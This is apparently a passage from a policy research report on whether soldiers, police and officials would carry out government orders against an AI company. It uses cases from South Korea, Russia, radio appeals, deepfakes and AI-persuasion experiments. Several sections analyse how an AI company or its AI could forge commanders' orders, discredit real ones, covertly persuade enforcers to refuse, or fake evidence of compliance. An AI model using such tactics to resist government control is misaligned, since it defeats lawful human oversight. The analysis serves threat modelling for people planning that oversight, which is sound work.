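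Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, also of the Capital Defense Command, received a similar order from his general, Lee Jin-woo. Cho testified that he asked Lee to reconsider, then told approaching reinforcements to wait on the far side of a Han River bridge. Other soldiers had orders to seize the election commission's servers. Their command's lawyers objected, and some soldiers spent the night in convenience stores and car parks. The deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, said that Yoon had told him by phone to help round people up, and that he stopped writing when he heard the names.

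Few people openly refused. Ryu Hyuk, an inspector general at the justice ministry, resigned on the spot when he was told to attend a meeting about martial law. Nearly everyone else shirked, though many did part of what they were told. Soldiers broke into the building, and police blocked the gates, so some lawmakers had to climb the fence.

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, it said that the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Forethought believes that the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. That seems right, but the commanders had help. Thousands of people had gathered outside, and aides piled furniture in the corridors. Much of the country was also watching live, so an officer told to drag out lawmakers knew that his family might see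 him do it.

### What obeying and refusing cost them

The courts have taken two years to judge choices that the soldiers had to make within minutes. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Constitutional Court found that the decree lacked legal grounds and that Yoon had not followed the required procedures. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against him. His offences included leaving nine ministers out of the cabinet meeting before the declaration, or telling them of it too late, and falsifying the official proclamation and later destroying it.

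Nobody at the Assembly that night could have known about the missing ministers, but the soldiers could see that they had been ordered to remove elected members from their own chamber. They had a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and this one was close enough to the textbook example that several officers recognised it as unlawful without help.

In a more recent ruling, on 4 December 2026, an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years over drones sent to Pyongyang in October 2024, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had accused him of trying to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. The next time a South Korean president announces a sudden emergency, officers will remember that case and may doubt the emergency, even if it is genuine.

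Those who took part have received long prison sentences. Yoon was sentenced to life for insurrection in February 2026. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, got 30 years and the army chief, Park An-su, got 10. Ryu, who resigned from the justice ministry that night, committed no crime, but the justice minister got 25 years. South China Morning Post's *South Korea’s ex-justice minister jailed for 25 years over martial law bid* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he had met his officials and checked whether the prisons had room for Yoon's critics.

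Shirking did not protect Kwak, who faced insurrection charges despite his doubts, because he had sent the troops. The next government gave medals to Cho, Kim Moon-sang and Kim Hyung-ki. Generals are in prison for obeying orders that night, but nobody went to prison for waiting. These outcomes will make South Korean officers more careful about unlawful orders, and probably about some lawful ones.

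### The first attempt to arrest Yoon, 3 January 2025

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office but left him in the presidential residence with his guards. He ignored three summonses from the Corruption Investigation Office, the agency that investigates senior officials. On 31 December a Seoul court issued a warrant for his arrest, valid until 6 January.

About 150 people, 30 of them investigators and the rest police, went to detain Yoon on the morning of 3 January. Only 80 entered the grounds at first. They got past the outer barriers and some soldiers guarding the site, and came within 200 metres of Yoon's living quarters, where they met about 200 guards and soldiers. The guards blocked the way with human shields and buses (Xinhua, *S. Korea's top court finalizes 7-year sentence for ex-President Yoon*, 2026). The head of the Presidential Security Service,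 Park Jong-jun, argued that the law protected places containing official secrets from a search. Yoon's lawyers argued that the investigators' agency had no power to investigate insurrection.

After about six hours the investigators left, citing the safety of their staff. Both they and the people facing them had obeyed orders, but the investigators were outnumbered.

### The second attempt, 15 January

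The police came back twelve days later with about 1,000 officers from Seoul and the surrounding region. They split the officers into groups to clear the barriers, make the arrests and take people away, and prepared cells at several police stations for any guards who resisted. The investigators arrived at 4:20 a.m. Police climbed over parked buses with ladders, cut through barbed wire and came in from a hiking trail behind the compound.

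About 30 lawmakers from Yoon's party stood in front of the gate. Prosecutors charged four of them with obstruction in August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *4 PPP lawmakers indicted for blocking investigators from detaining ex-President Yoon* (2026). Most of the guards stayed indoors or let the police pass, and there was no serious fighting. At 10:33 the authorities announced they had arrested Yoon. He said in a video that he had given himself up to prevent bloodshed. The operation took about six hours, as long as the failed attempt.

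### What changed in twelve days

The guards could tell whether they were outnumbered. In the first attempt, on 3 January, they outnumbered the 80 people who came through the gate by more than two to one. In the second, the police had about five times as many people as the guards' human wall had in the first. The police let the press report several days beforehand that they would send 1,000 officers, so each guard knew that his colleagues had heard the figure too.

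The investigators also made it riskier for guards to obey orders to block the warrant and safer to refuse. They wrote to the security service and the defence ministry that anyone who obstructed the warrant risked prosecution and the loss of his pension, and that anyone who disobeyed an order to obstruct it would not be punished. On the morning of the operation, the police repeated the warning over loudspeakers and promised leniency to guards who cooperated.

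The warning was credible because the police had already begun to act on it. They summoned Park for questioning, and on 10 January he resigned. They obtained a warrant for his deputy, Kim Seong-hoon, who took over and wanted to keep resisting. A judge had also dismissed the lawyers' objection to the original warrant, and a court had issued a new one, so it was harder to claim the arrest was illegal.

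The guards were divided by then. Someone argued on the service's internal network that blocking the warrant was illegal. Kim had the post taken down, but staff protests got it restored. Some managers asked him to resign. On 14 January, the army unit that guarded the outer grounds approved the police's entry, although the security service said the unit had no right to do so. So by the morning of the arrest, a guard who intended to stand aside had good reason to think others would too.

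Two leaders of the guard have since gone to prison, along with one of their senior subordinates. In July 2026 a court sentenced Park to four years and Kim to five (한, *'尹 체포방해' 당시 경호처 처·차장 1심 실형…법정구속*, 2026). The judges called it a serious crime to use a state body's chain of command to block a warrant. In October an appeals court cut Park's sentence to three years, partly because his resignation had affected how the guards responded later (Seoul Shinmun, *‘尹 체포방해’ 박종준 전 경호처장 항소심서 징역 4년→3년 감형… “책임 인정, 반성해*, 2026). An official who has backed the wrong side can therefore still get a shorter sentence by giving up early.

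Nobody can say which change mattered most, because they all came in the same twelve days. The number of police alone might have been enough to get them through the gate, but it would not explain why so few guards tried to stop them.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Russian ground units, June 2023 | South Korean soldiers, December 2024 | Yoon's guards, 15 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Clear once Putin had spoken, but not how much force he wanted | A president's order, used against elected lawmakers | A court warrant, against the orders of the guards' own chief |
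| Risk of obeying | Death in combat | Prison later, little danger on the night | Arrest, prison and loss of pension |
| Expected winner | Uncertain all day | Yoon at first, then the Assembly | The police |
| Time available | About 24 hours | About two and a half hours before the vote | Twelve days since the first attempt |

A clear legal order was not enough by itself. Putin's speech made clear which side was the government, but Wagner kept advancing for another ten hours. On 3 January the Korean investigators had a valid warrant but withdrew. Enforcers acted, or stopped resisting, when the law and the likely outcome favored the same side.

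On the night of martial law in Seoul, delay helped the lawmakers, because they needed only to reach the chamber and vote. But during the arrest, delay helped the police, who used it to gather people and let the guards' doubts grow. A government moving against an AI company would want to know which situation it was in before deciding whether to wait.

The Russian case was more physically dangerous than the Korean one, in which soldiers and guards risked their careers and freedom but hardly anyone expected to be killed. Some Russian units may have stayed in barracks because they feared being shot, even if they thought the government would win.

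### Which case most resembles an order against an AI company

Wagner was the only company among the three targets, and it resembled an AI company in some ways. The state had come to depend on it for work that its own forces could not easily do. A ministry then gave it a deadline to accept government control, and its owner acted before the deadline. But Wagner had thousands of armed veterans, whereas an AI company has engineers and a few security guards. The comparison is useful only if the AI company has already acquired weapons, such as the drones in Forethought's scenario, and in that case it is discouraging.

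The martial law case is closer to a different danger, in which a president sends soldiers to seize an AI company for his own purposes. It offers some hope that officers would stall. But the officers in that case hesitated in large part because of the building they were in, and few of them would feel the same about a server hall.

The attempts to arrest Yoon are the best match for a justified order. Civilian investigators and police had to carry out a court warrant at a single fortified site while lawyers called it invalid and supporters gathered outside. Most of the lawful measures open to an American government would look like that. The police obeyed both times, although the first attempt failed because too few of them came. Their obedience supports the assumption that enforcers will obey when the order is ordinary police work.

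Yoon's guards correspond to the company's own staff, not the state's enforcers. They had sworn to serve the presidency and were legally required to protect the president, so they had a much better reason to resist than a contractor guarding a data centre. Even so, most gave in once they expected to lose and be punished. A company's guards would probably give in sooner, and its engineers might too if the government promised in advance not to prosecute them for cooperating.

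The analogy is weakest on timing. Yoon could do little during the twelve days, because he was one man in a house with police outside. An AI company whose systems kept running could do a great deal in that time, and it would have learned from the first attempt how the government intended to get in. Arresting its chief executive also might not end the standoff, as arresting Yoon did. A government that might get only one chance should therefore send the thousand officers, the written warnings and the offer of leniency the first time.

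## Propaganda and forged messages aimed at troops

The police who came for Yoon used loudspeakers to warn his guards what would happen to anyone who resisted. An AI company could also try to communicate with the people sent against it, and it could forge their superiors' voices and faces.

A message can change what a soldier wants, for instance by convincing him that the government is breaking the law. It can also change what he expects others to do, such as by
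 persuading him that half his battalion has gone home. Or it can leave him unsure what the order is and who gave it, so that he doesn't know how to obey even if he is eager to.

Changing what people want is slow and can backfire, as in Grewal's experiment, where the protesters' slogan moved conscripts and volunteers in opposite directions. Changing what they expect requires a message that many of them see. A single forged call to one officer might be enough to create doubt about an order, but the doubt may last only until he calls someone to check.

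### Radio appeals to the Lord's Resistance Army

The best measurement of how messages affect armed people comes from central Africa. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group founded in northern Uganda in 1988, abducted children and forced them to fight. In 2008 a military offensive scattered its fighters across the borderlands of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. The United Nations and several charities then helped small radio stations broadcast appeals for them to come home. Some broadcasts explained Uganda's amnesty and how to surrender safely. In others, parents and former fighters spoke to those still in the LRA.

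Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, estimated how much difference this made. They compared places equally far from an antenna, where one may get a clear signal and another almost none because a ridge is in the way, which has nothing to do with the war. Comparing places with and without a station could have misled them, because people may have built stations where the fighting was worst. The researchers divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and followed each one from 2008 to 2015, as stations opened and improved their antennas. Some squares were within range of several stations, so fighters there could hear more appeals each day. As a check, the researchers placed imaginary stations on the map at random and found that these had no effect.

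*Rebel radio* (American Economic Association, 2020) estimates that the broadcasts accounted for 297 of the 2,073 recorded returns, or about one in seven, and prevented roughly 1,151 deaths. An extra 20 minutes of messages a day reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by 1%. An earlier version of the paper (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2018) credited the broadcasts with 520 returns and at least 2,222 fewer deaths, so the totals evidently depend a good deal on how they are calculated.

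They also surveyed former fighters in northern Congo. Nearly all had heard the appeals or other fighters discussing them, and 67% said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to return. That is far more than one in seven, presumably because many who found the messages persuasive would have escaped anyway. The survey also left out everyone who heard the broadcasts and stayed. A company that counted how many soldiers found its messages convincing would overestimate their effect in the same way.

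Armand and colleagues could not tell whether the broadcasts worked by changing what fighters wanted or what they expected to happen if they surrendered. The broadcasts had more effect when cotton prices rose and less when peanut prices rose, but the researchers could not establish why.

Professional soldiers differ from LRA fighters in most of the ways that helped the broadcasts succeed. Many LRA members were captives, and the group killed people it suspected of disloyalty, so many listeners probably already wanted to leave and needed to know that it was safe. Radio was also their main source of news. An American soldier deployed to a data centre can check a message by phone or ask a sergeant about it, and does not have to defect to get home. The appeals also relied on an amnesty, which only a government can grant. A company cannot promise soldiers that they will go unpunished for disobeying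 the president unless it expects to replace him.

Even with such a receptive audience, 297 returns in eight years is fewer than one a week, much too slow to help a company facing a raid the next morning.

The Ugandan example is more useful to a government that wants to offer leniency to the company's engineers. The engineers would have to believe the offer. People listening in Uganda had good reason to trust the amnesty, because more than 27,000 former combatants had gone home under it by 2015.

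### The NATO experiment on soldiers in an exercise

In 2018, researchers from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia tested whether they could influence soldiers to leave their positions or neglect their duties during a military exercise in an allied country. They worked alongside the team playing the enemy. *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) reports that they succeeded "on a number of occasions", but omits the success rate for reasons of operational security.

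*Camouflage for the Digital Domain* (Bay, Batrla and Twetman, 2020), a later report from the centre, says the preparation took less than a month and the advertising budget was about $60. The team identified more than 150 soldiers, and some soldiers left their positions against orders.

Neither report says how many soldiers left, so it could have been two or fifty. The researchers also describe no comparison group, and a few people wander off in any exercise. The stakes were low, because leaving a post during an exercise endangers nobody. It is also unclear whether the soldiers who left thought they had received a new order or just wanted to be somewhere else. Still, the experiment shows that a handful of people with almost no money could reach individual soldiers and get some of them to disobey. An AI company could try the same thing on thousands of people at once, because AI agents can now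 do much of the work that took the researchers weeks.

Some of the defences worked. Within two hours, Facebook suspended pages that imitated the official army page. The armed forces reported several of the fake pages and profiles, and once circulated a warning. But some fake pages about the exercise stayed up for two weeks, which would be too long in a crisis that lasted a day. Facebook never suspended the researchers' closed groups or two of their five fake profiles.

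Reporting also works only if the platform is willing to help. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube, both build their own AI models. If the government were moving against one of them, soldiers would be asking that company to take down forgeries that might save it.

### Forged and disputed videos

A forged video of a president or general could reach far more people than the researchers did. The table lists the main cases and shows whether any soldier, police officer or official is known to have acted on them.

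| Case | What it might have changed | Did any enforcer change course? |
|---|---|---|
| President Bongo's New Year address, Gabon, 31 December 2018 | Beliefs about who was in charge | A small group attempted a coup, but the video was probably genuine |
| Zelensky tells troops to surrender, March 2022 | Beliefs about what the orders were | Only an unconfirmed boast that some troops surrendered |
| General Zaluzhny calls for a march on Kyiv, November 2023 | What soldiers wanted, and whose orders they followed | None known |
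| Impostor poses as the US Secretary of State, mid-2025 | Beliefs about who was speaking | None known |
| News report of a coup in France, December 2025 | Beliefs about what others were doing | None known |
| Indian defence chief says 30,000 soldiers have resigned, July 2026 | Beliefs about what others were doing | None known |
| Document removing an Indian army commander, October 2026 | Beliefs about who was in command | None known |

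A fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In it, he seemed to say that he had resigned and that his soldiers should lay down their arms. Hackers put it on a Ukrainian news site and changed the text at the bottom of a television channel's screen to match. The video was so badly made that pro-Kremlin channels soon admitted it was fake, though they boasted that some Ukrainian troops had surrendered because of it, according to *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) by DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation. DFRLab offers no evidence that any did.

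Michigan Public (2022) reported that Ukrainian officials had been warning about such a video for weeks. One warning, quoted by IFLScience, was that a forgery would try to "incite our troops to retreat". Zelensky quickly dismissed the video as childish. Because the forgery was also unconvincing, nobody can say whether the warnings and the fast rebuttal would have been enough against a good one. Experts cited in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) expected later fakes to be better.

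The first version of a fake video of General Valerii Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, surfaced on the evening of 7 November 2023, according to the Kyiv Post. In the video, Zaluzhny seemed to call Zelensky an enemy of the state and to tell soldiers to disobey their commanders' "criminal orders" and enter Kyiv. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, called it a high-quality fake, although DFRLab noticed awkward gestures. The timing suited the forgers, because one of Zaluzhny's aides had died in an explosion the day before and the general and the president really were at odds. A government centre exposed the fake the next day, Detector Media reported, and no unit marched on Kyiv.

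Any officer who considered marching could have asked Zaluzhny's staff whether the message was real. The military's advice, published by RBC-Ukraine, was to check whether a video had appeared on an official channel, but that check fails if someone has hacked the channel.

Gabon is the only case in the table in which soldiers acted. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and stayed abroad for treatment, while his government released very little information. In his New Year address he looked stiff and hardly blinked, and a political opponent called the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers seized the state radio station before dawn, but their coup attempt failed within hours. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, according to the German broadcaster DW.

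Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reported that the forensics specialist Hany Farid thought something looked wrong, while the detection firm Deeptrace Labs doubted that the video was a deepfake, and neither was sure. Forensic analysis has never shown that it was one, according to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, which attributes Bongo's appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Ondo Obiang's complaint would also make sense if he thought the video was real and showed a sick man. The plotters appeared to be a small group, as Garowe Online's *Gabon soldiers seize state radio in apparent coup attempt* noted at the time, and the rest of the army did not join them.

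The Gabon video was at most a pretext for people who were probably looking for one. The government's main problem was that its president could not answer questions in public, as Zelensky could. A government moving against an AI company would have a similar problem if its leader were ill, travelling or out of contact when the rumours began.

### More realistic fakes, but few known effects

Forgeries have since become easier to make and more realistic. In December 2025 a teenager in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated news report of a military coup in France. It drew more than 12 million views, according to News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*. Le Figaro reported, in an article listed in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025), that one African president contacted Emmanuel Macron to ask what was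 happening. According to heise online's *Fake news about coup*, Facebook would not block the video, and Macron complained that Meta was "making fun of the sovereignty of democracies".

No French soldier is known to have reacted. Anyone in a French barracks could see that there was no coup, but a president thousands of kilometres away had to ask. Ukrainian soldiers were likewise better placed than outsiders to recognise the fake videos of weeping or surrendering Ukrainian soldiers that spread in November 2025. DW's *Fact check* (2025) pointed out that one supposed conscript gave his age as 23, when Ukraine conscripted nobody under 25, an error a Ukrainian soldier would spot at once. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) reported that the campaign was aimed at audiences abroad.

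In a raid on a data centre, the soldiers at the gate would be the hardest people to deceive about what was happening there. Reserve units, governors and engineers in other states would have less information.

Two Indian forgeries from 2026 come closer to what a company might attempt. In July, during student protests in New Delhi, a fake video showed the head of the armed forces saying that more than 30,000 soldiers had resigned because the police had beaten their children. Prokerala's *Jantar Mantar protests* (2026) reports that the government's fact-checkers blamed Pakistani propaganda accounts. In Granovetter's terms, believing that 30,000 others had already refused would meet almost any soldier's threshold. But a soldier could also see that nobody in his own barracks had left. In October, a fake document claimed that the army had removed Lieutenant General Balbir Singh from his command,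 according to Chouhan's *Fake Document Claiming Army Commanders Removal Debunked* (2026). An officer who believed it might have wondered whether to follow Singh's next order.

Someone who impersonates an official in private messages avoids the publicity that exposes a fake. In mid-2025 someone used AI to pose as Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, in messages to at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor. Goldman (2025) reports that the messages included voicemails imitating his voice. One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", according to Fortune (2025).

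Another impostor, posing as former president Petro Poroshenko on a video call, did fool members of Ukraine's International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers. They agreed with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky, but there is no sign that they disobeyed an order. DFRLab concluded that such forgeries had not fooled a broad audience by April 2024, which probably explained why the more recent ones had narrower targets.

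A forged public video can persuade soldiers that all their colleagues have seen it too, which Singh thought a successful coup broadcast had to do, but officials will also see it and deny it. Officials may not notice a forged private message, but the soldier who receives it won't know whether anyone else did.

The record is incomplete because armies have good reason to hide that their troops fell for a fake, and undetected forgeries can't be counted. View counts don't show what people did after seeing a video. Ukrainian soldiers were also defending their country against an invasion, so they had good reason to distrust an order to surrender. An American officer who already thought a raid was illegal might be much more willing to believe a message calling it off.

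### Checking who gave an order

Armies have dealt with forged orders for centuries. Important orders travel over closed military networks and carry a code that the recipient can check against one he already holds. This works even if an impostor sounds exactly like the general, because he doesn't have the code. If an order has no code, the recipient can call back on a number he already knows.

Some invented numbers illustrate why this is better than training people to spot fakes. Suppose that in every 100 operations, officers receive one genuine message calling the operation off and 20 forged ones. By looking and listening carefully, they catch 90% of the forgeries but also reject 10% of the genuine messages. The share of accepted messages that are genuine is then

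0.9 / (0.9 + 2) ≈ 31%

If they ring headquarters instead, and a forger can beat that check only one time in a thousand, the share is

1 / (1 + 0.02) ≈ 98%

If an order passes through four levels and each spends 15 minutes calling back to confirm it, the operation starts an hour later. In the earlier example of a 24-hour crisis, where the government had already used 20 hours, it would still have three hours left. This assumes that the phones work and that someone at headquarters answers.

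Most of the people a government would need have no military codes for verifying orders. A utility engineer or a cloud company's night shift would get a phone call or email from a stranger demanding something drastic and urgent, which is also what a fraud looks like. They could check a court order against the court's records, unless the judge had sealed it. Otherwise the government would have to arrange contacts and passwords with them in advance, which might alert the AI company, particularly if it were a customer of the utility or cloud company or, like Google, were itself the cloud provider.

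Officials who learned from the government's recent conduct in the Anthropic dispute to treat a social media post as an order would be easier to fool with a forged post.

Commanders could also keep outside messages from reaching soldiers. Collecting phones for a few hours is simple, and Russia's parliament banned soldiers from carrying internet-connected devices after investigators tracked them through their posts. Keeping soldiers offline for longer is harder. Bay and colleagues found recent exercise routes from a military base on a fitness app, even though that military had a social media policy, and RUSI's *Soldiers and Social Media in the Age of Connectivity Saturation* notes that soldiers may have several accounts under different names.

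Taking phones away has a more serious drawback if the order is unlawful. On the night of martial law in Seoul, soldiers without phones would have learned of the Assembly's vote only if their officers chose to tell them.

### When soldiers doubt genuine orders

The warnings that protect soldiers from forgeries may also lead them to doubt a real order. Farid told Mother Jones that it sometimes hardly matters whether a video is fake, because the mere possibility can "undermine credibility and cast doubt". A company might make officers doubt the president's real televised order just by announcing that it was AI-generated.

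Doubt also gives reluctant people an excuse. An officer who stalls because he dislikes an order can say he thought it was forged, and a court-martial would struggle to prove otherwise. In the earlier formula, this lowers d, the penalty for refusing. With b = 1 and c = 1, cutting d from 4 to 1 raises the confidence he needs before he obeys from 17% to 33%. If the company might end up in power and c is 5, the same cut raises it from 50% to 71%. A working telephone line removes most of this excuse, because the court would ask why he didn't call to check.

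Soldiers also need to know what to do while they wait for confirmation. If the rule is to carry on with the last confirmed order, a forged recall achieves nothing, but a genuine one, perhaps issued after a judge has blocked the operation, takes effect late. If the rule is to stop, anyone who can raise a doubt can halt the operation. The sensible choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Engineers shutting down a data centre might reasonably carry on, because they can switch it back on, while soldiers about to use force on people should stop.

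If troops came to distrust everything they saw on a screen, they could still rely on orders given in person by people they know. A private gets his orders from a sergeant standing in front of him, and a captain can drive to see his colonel. That makes the last steps of the chain of command very hard to forge. A small operation near a base could run almost entirely face to face, but one that depends on distant headquarters or on civilians in several states could not.

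The government, for its part, would have trouble knowing whether its own people had obeyed. NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that Russian units have used AI-generated videos to claim the capture of towns they did not control. The Russian command reportedly dismissed a regiment commander for passing off altered footage as real advances (NV, *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*, 2026). A unit reluctant to enter a data centre could likewise send back convincing fake pictures of a dark server hall, and the government might not discover the deception until the company's systems acted again. An on-site inspection or an electricity meter reading would be harder to fake than a video.

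Authentication can confirm that an order came from the right office, but not that the official who gave it made a sound decision. If someone, perhaps an AI system over weeks of conversation, had persuaded the official to call off the operation, the order to stand down would be genuine and would pass every check.

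## How far conversation with an AI changes beliefs and actions

A soldier who has checked where an order came from may still refuse it because a chatbot has convinced him that it is wrong. Several large experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how much conversations with chatbots change people's minds, and a few also measured whether people then acted on their changed views. None of them involved soldiers or orders, so they can only suggest how a unit sent against an AI company would react.

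### AI against debaters and canvassers

In 2021 an AI debating system could not match professional debaters, and a 2023 review found that AI was on average no more persuasive than people. By June 2026 the results were very different. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published their plans for all four experiments before collecting data.

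In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | How many | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
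|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and reading what it would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could be chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

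These points measure distance along a scale, so a lead of 5 points does not mean 5% more people changed sides. Among participants who started opposed to the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of humans. Some of these participants probably started near the middle of the scale and might have changed sides anyway.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But the share of people who gave anything, which is the closer parallel to refusing an order, was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so much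 of the AI's lead came from donors giving larger amounts.

### Why the AI was more persuasive

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words and waited 92 seconds. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

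Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words mattered because they contained more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations with human or AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were very poor at noticing which persuaders had told them falsehoods.

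The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The restrictions changed speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more, and conversations with more claims may have differed in other ways. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, supports the emphasis on evidence. An AI barred from using evidence or reasoned argument was much less persuasive than the other versions, while one that wrote about half as much as usual still had a large effect.

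The AI's advantage from producing more text depends on the soldier having time to read it, as he would while waiting in barracks with his phone but not while guarding a gate. Saying 294 words over the telephone would take about two minutes, so the AI would lose most of its advantage in speed. But even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and a company could assign such an AI to every soldier in a battalion.

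### Assistants that people already use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics. A company that already supplies an assistant might try to influence its users during their ordinary work instead.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four normal weeks, they instructed the assistant to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by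 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

The quiet campaign reached few people. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give the assistant more openings, 40% of users never encountered the argument. Users whose habits created more openings heard it more often but were no more persuaded, so a passing mention seems to have little effect. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

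A bolder company could have its AI push users harder, but people would notice. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it.

In a crisis, soldiers might raise the subject themselves, which would remove the main obstacle that Velez and colleagues found. A lieutenant ordered to surround a data centre might well ask his AI assistant whether the order was lawful. That conversation would resemble the open one, which had ten times the effect. Even an accurate answer could leave him more doubtful, because federal courts disagreed in 2026 about much milder measures against Anthropic.

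A long relationship with an assistant might also make people more receptive to it, though the evidence is thin. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated contact than on whether the chatbot had been given personal information about them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) likewise found that neither a warm tone nor tailoring the conversation to the user significantly raised trust. A company would therefore gain little from building a psychological profile of each soldier, and might gain more if its AI had been his assistant for years. Neither experiment tested whether anyone would defy an employer, let alone a commander, on a familiar chatbot's advice. Researchers are only beginning to collect data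 on repeated persuasion, as in *Talk2AI* (2026), which records people discussing the same topic with an AI over four weeks.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg's team asked participants from all four experiments to answer again. In the first three, 2,782 people gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they gave away.

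Effects last better over a few weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment led by Hackenburg, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In a side test by Velez's team, in which an assistant praised social media, about 60% remained after three weeks. The topics and AI models differed, so these figures don't show a single rate of decline, but in both studies a large part of the effect disappeared within weeks.

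A company would do best to make its case shortly before the order. In the basic income experiment, the quiet campaign had roughly three times its overall effect among people who had talked about a relevant subject in the last 24 hours, but less than twice its overall effect among those who had done so in the last week. These people chose what to talk about, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

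The company can time its persuasion well only if it knows when the order will come, so if the government acts without warning, the company will persuade people too early or too late.

### From agreeing to acting

A soldier can agree with a chatbot's arguments against an order and still obey it. A conversation may also lead someone to refuse an order without changing his mind, because he already objected and needed only encouragement.

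Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, compared an AI's effects on opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The AI tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, using their own name and email address. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed opinions most were not those that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

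The comparison covered so few versions that it could have missed a moderate or even strong link. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any link harder to detect. The safest conclusion is that nobody can use a change in opinion to predict how many people will act.

In the same experiments, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act got more signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A company that wanted soldiers to refuse an order would therefore gain more from finding those who already disliked it than from arguing with those who approved of it.

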